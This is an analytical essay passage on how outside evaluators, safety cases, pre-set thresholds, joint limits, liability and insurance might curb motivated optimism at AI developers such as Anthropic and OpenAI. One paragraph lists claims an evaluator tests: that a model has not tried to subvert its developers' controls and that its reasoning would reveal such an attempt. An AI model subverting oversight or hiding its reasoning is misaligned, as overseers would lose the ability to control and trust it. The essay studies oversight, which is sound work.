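Developers used to control both what outside reviewers saw and whether their findings were published. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had to trust that a harsher review would also have been published.

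In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms.

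OpenAI followed on November 16 with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own arrangement, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms.

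| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can remove information in set categories and decides what belongs in them | It can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
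| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether the company removed anything and whether findings depended on it | How removals affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, Apollo's terms require them to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That requirement may deter a worried engineer from contacting them. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects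 to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of its reports. But managers in denial would refuse to confirm a danger because they sincerely don't believe in it. Apollo may tell readers about such a refusal, so they can at least see that there is a disagreement.

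METR's terms at Anthropic are more generous, but they still let the company control which evidence is published. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

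Such removals do less harm inside the company than outside it. Directors who see the full findings can challenge a manager's optimism, and Transluce will give its complete report to the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board. Rivals see only the published version, so they may never learn of a flaw they share. An evaluator can therefore end denial in one company without affecting the rest of the industry.

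### How evaluators can avoid sharing the company's optimism

An outside evaluator who spends months inside a developer may start to think like its staff. In Bénabou's model, this is less likely if the evaluator loses little from the company's mistakes. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, though it got free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

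Evaluators can also want things other than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Suppose the hope of being invited back leads an evaluator to multiply the odds that a model is safe by 1.5. If the evaluator should have estimated a 10% chance of danger, the estimate would fall to 6.9%.

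A legal right of access would remove this motive. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic hopes to propose by mid-December 2026 ways for governments to fund such evaluators and protect their access.

Evaluators can have the opposite bias if alarming reports bring them donations or attention. Repeatable tests guard against both biases because other people can check the results. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She also warned that repeating an evaluation may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

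Evidence that doesn't come from the company's staff also helps. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the models, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

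METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had reached a correct and convenient conclusion without adequate support. A company can do this several times without harm before it reaches a wrong conclusion in the same way.

Evaluators could also study the raw data and write down an estimate of the risk before reading the company's argument that the risk is low. In Linda Babcock's lawsuit experiment, people were less biased if they read the case file before learning which side they were on.

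### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a main claim, such as "staff can use this model without serious risk", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with a test or a calculation. British offshore oil regulators adopted the method after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

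Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what the smaller claims about an AI model might be. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo will examine: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, strong tests do not provoke subversion, the model has not attempted it during internal use, and the model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

In Bénabou's model, a good safety case raises m, the direct burden of denial. A manager who calls a result minor has to say which claim it affects and why that claim still holds. If this raises m from 0 to 0.1 in the team of four, the minimum s for collective denial rises from 0.26 to 0.33, so a team with an s of 0.3 would have to face the news.

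A bad safety case could make denial easier by giving people an official document to believe in. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

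A safety case can miss hazards when the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the hazard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. About 40% of the hazards they had listed were still open when they handed it over.

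The review also criticised the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, for endorsing the work without having read the reports. An outside check like this can be worse than none, because it makes everyone else more confident.

The review is good evidence that a false belief can survive a formal safety process, but weaker evidence that the belief was motivated. Thirty years of safe flights could mislead even people who had nothing to gain from believing the aircraft was safe, and NASA's successful launches may have had the same effect. A new AI model has no long record, but its developer's staff can still assume it is safe because the previous model was.

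OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes them as part of a process that requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Transluce will see some of the safety case documents. Outsiders would learn more from them if a separate team wrote the strongest case that the model was dangerous, and directors read both cases.

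Directors should look closely at any claim that several safeguards would all have to fail for an attack to succeed. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But if 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, about 21 in a thousand get through. An optimistic author can make a model look about twenty times safer by leaving out the shared weakness.

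### Thresholds fixed before the result

Bénabou lists two habits that recur in disasters from NASA to Enron: avoiding information beforehand and changing the standard of evidence afterwards. A threshold set in advance is meant to prevent the second. Before anyone knows the result, the developer decides what result would make it stop.

A fixed limit would have helped the developer in the earlier example, whose standard started at 4 failures in 1,000 trials and loosened by up to 20% with each new model. With a limit of 5 in 1,000, the developer would have approved the next model, at 4.8, but stopped the one after that, at 5.8.

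A public threshold also raises m, because a manager who wants to continue has to break a promise openly. To rule out collective denial, m must be larger where people depend more on hope. In the team of four, it must exceed about 0.33 when s is 0.5.

Thresholds are hardest to apply when a measurement falls close to them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a figure above 2 as plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

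METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Honest people can disagree about such a close call. Motivated belief would also lead a company to judge that its models were below the threshold, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

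A developer can reduce this freedom by deciding in advance how to treat uncertainty. METR estimated from a combined benchmark score that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that had promised to act once its best estimate reached 2 would not have to act on this result, but one that had promised to act unless it was confident that the figure was below 2 would.

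### Promises that depend on rivals

A threshold is only useful if the developer keeps its promise to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports, including the ones METR reviewed.

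Critics reply that a promise to pause is pointless if the company abandons it when a pause becomes likely. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports on a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

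Anthropic's reason could be sound, since stopping alone would achieve little if its rivals would continue at the same speed regardless. But the belief that they would is convenient for a company that wants to continue. In the earlier race of four developers, one or two that visibly held back could end denial in the rest. A credible promise to pause could have a similar effect before any bad news arrived, because each rival would have one less reckless competitor to fear.

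The timing fits either explanation. A company that wanted to escape its promise would do so as its models approached the threshold, but that is also when it would discover that the threshold was badly designed. Requiring a year's wait before any weaker rule took effect would help to distinguish the two explanations, because the developer couldn't weaken a rule in response to a result it already had.

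Some policies promise safeguards but let the developer relax them if a rival does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Such a clause keeps a company from losing customers to a reckless competitor when the loss would benefit no one.

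The clause also gives the company a reason to think badly of its rivals. Suppose two developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and each wants to stay 5 points ahead of the other. Both underestimate their rival by 10 points. The first developer thinks its rival blocks 80%, so it relaxes to 85%. The rival then thinks the first blocks 75%, so it relaxes to 80%. After each has relaxed its safeguards four times, they block 55% and 50%, and each has believed throughout that it was the safer company. Accurate information about each other's safeguards would have prevented this, so evaluators who work at several developers could be especially useful.

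### Agreeing on a limit

Rivals could instead make commitments jointly. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

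In the race model, an agreement that everyone keeps reduces the harm a developer expects from its rivals after bad news. For one of four developers with an s of 0.4, the comfort of denial drops from 1.54 to 0.56, well below the 1.2 that the developer would lose from a mistake. The agreement would therefore make it easier to admit that a model was dangerous, as well as to stop.

The developers would need a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

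Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Developers could then stay under the limit while building more dangerous systems.

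Even with a perfect measure of a model's abilities, someone would still have to decide whether its safeguards were adequate. If each developer judges its own safeguards, the agreement leaves room for denial about them instead of about the model's abilities. Developers could ask evaluators chosen by a rival to decide, though those evaluators would need to be able to protect trade secrets.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to limit what they sell can be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for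 one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. Guidance would also test the companies' sincerity. At present a leader can say that the law prevents an agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether this is a real constraint or an excuse. If regulators said clearly which talks were legal and the companies still didn't hold them, leaders could no longer blame the law.

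Developers have already made a weaker joint promise. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors, according to Anthropic's announcement. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's pilot may satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's own promise of employee-like access. Promises that every rival can accept tend to be easier to keep than those a single leader makes under public pressure.

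### Making mistakes more expensive

Liability law changes f, a developer's loss from its own mistake. In the testing example, a developer whose three rivals all skip the test prefers ignorance when f is 1.2. If the law raised f to 1.9, the developer would test even if none of its rivals did.

Liability can reward ignorance, as a duty to publish results can, if a company that knew about a danger pays much more than one that never looked. Courts can avoid this by treating a failure to run a reasonable test as negligence in itself. Liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, so it works better against moderate accidents than catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed larger damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a developer would pay for the risk it took while it can still afford to. Higher penalties might also deter known risks without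 making anyone's beliefs more accurate, as Mayraz's wheat-price experiment suggests.

Insurance would provide an outside estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 200 chance of causing $20 billion in damage over a year, so that a fair premium would be $100 million. Managers who think the chance is 1 in 1,000 would consider anything above $20 million overpriced, and their complaints would show how far their view differed from the insurer's. An insurer could also demand tests before covering a model.

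However, insurers have their own reasons to avoid pricing AI risk. They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If an insurer underestimates the risk, its low premium adds to false confidence about safety.

If an accident at an American nuclear reactor causes more damage than the reactor's insurance covers, every nuclear operator in the country has to contribute to the cost. In the race model, a rule like this encourages denial, but the industry's history suggests that shared risk can also lead companies to check one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they did so because they knew another accident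 anywhere could ruin them all.

Reactor operators could send inspectors to one another's plants and put pressure on careless companies. Bénabou's model leaves this response out, because people in it can dread their colleagues' mistakes but can't do anything about them. Reactor operators sold electricity in separate regions and rarely competed for customers, so they had less to lose than AI developers would by opening their facilities to one another.
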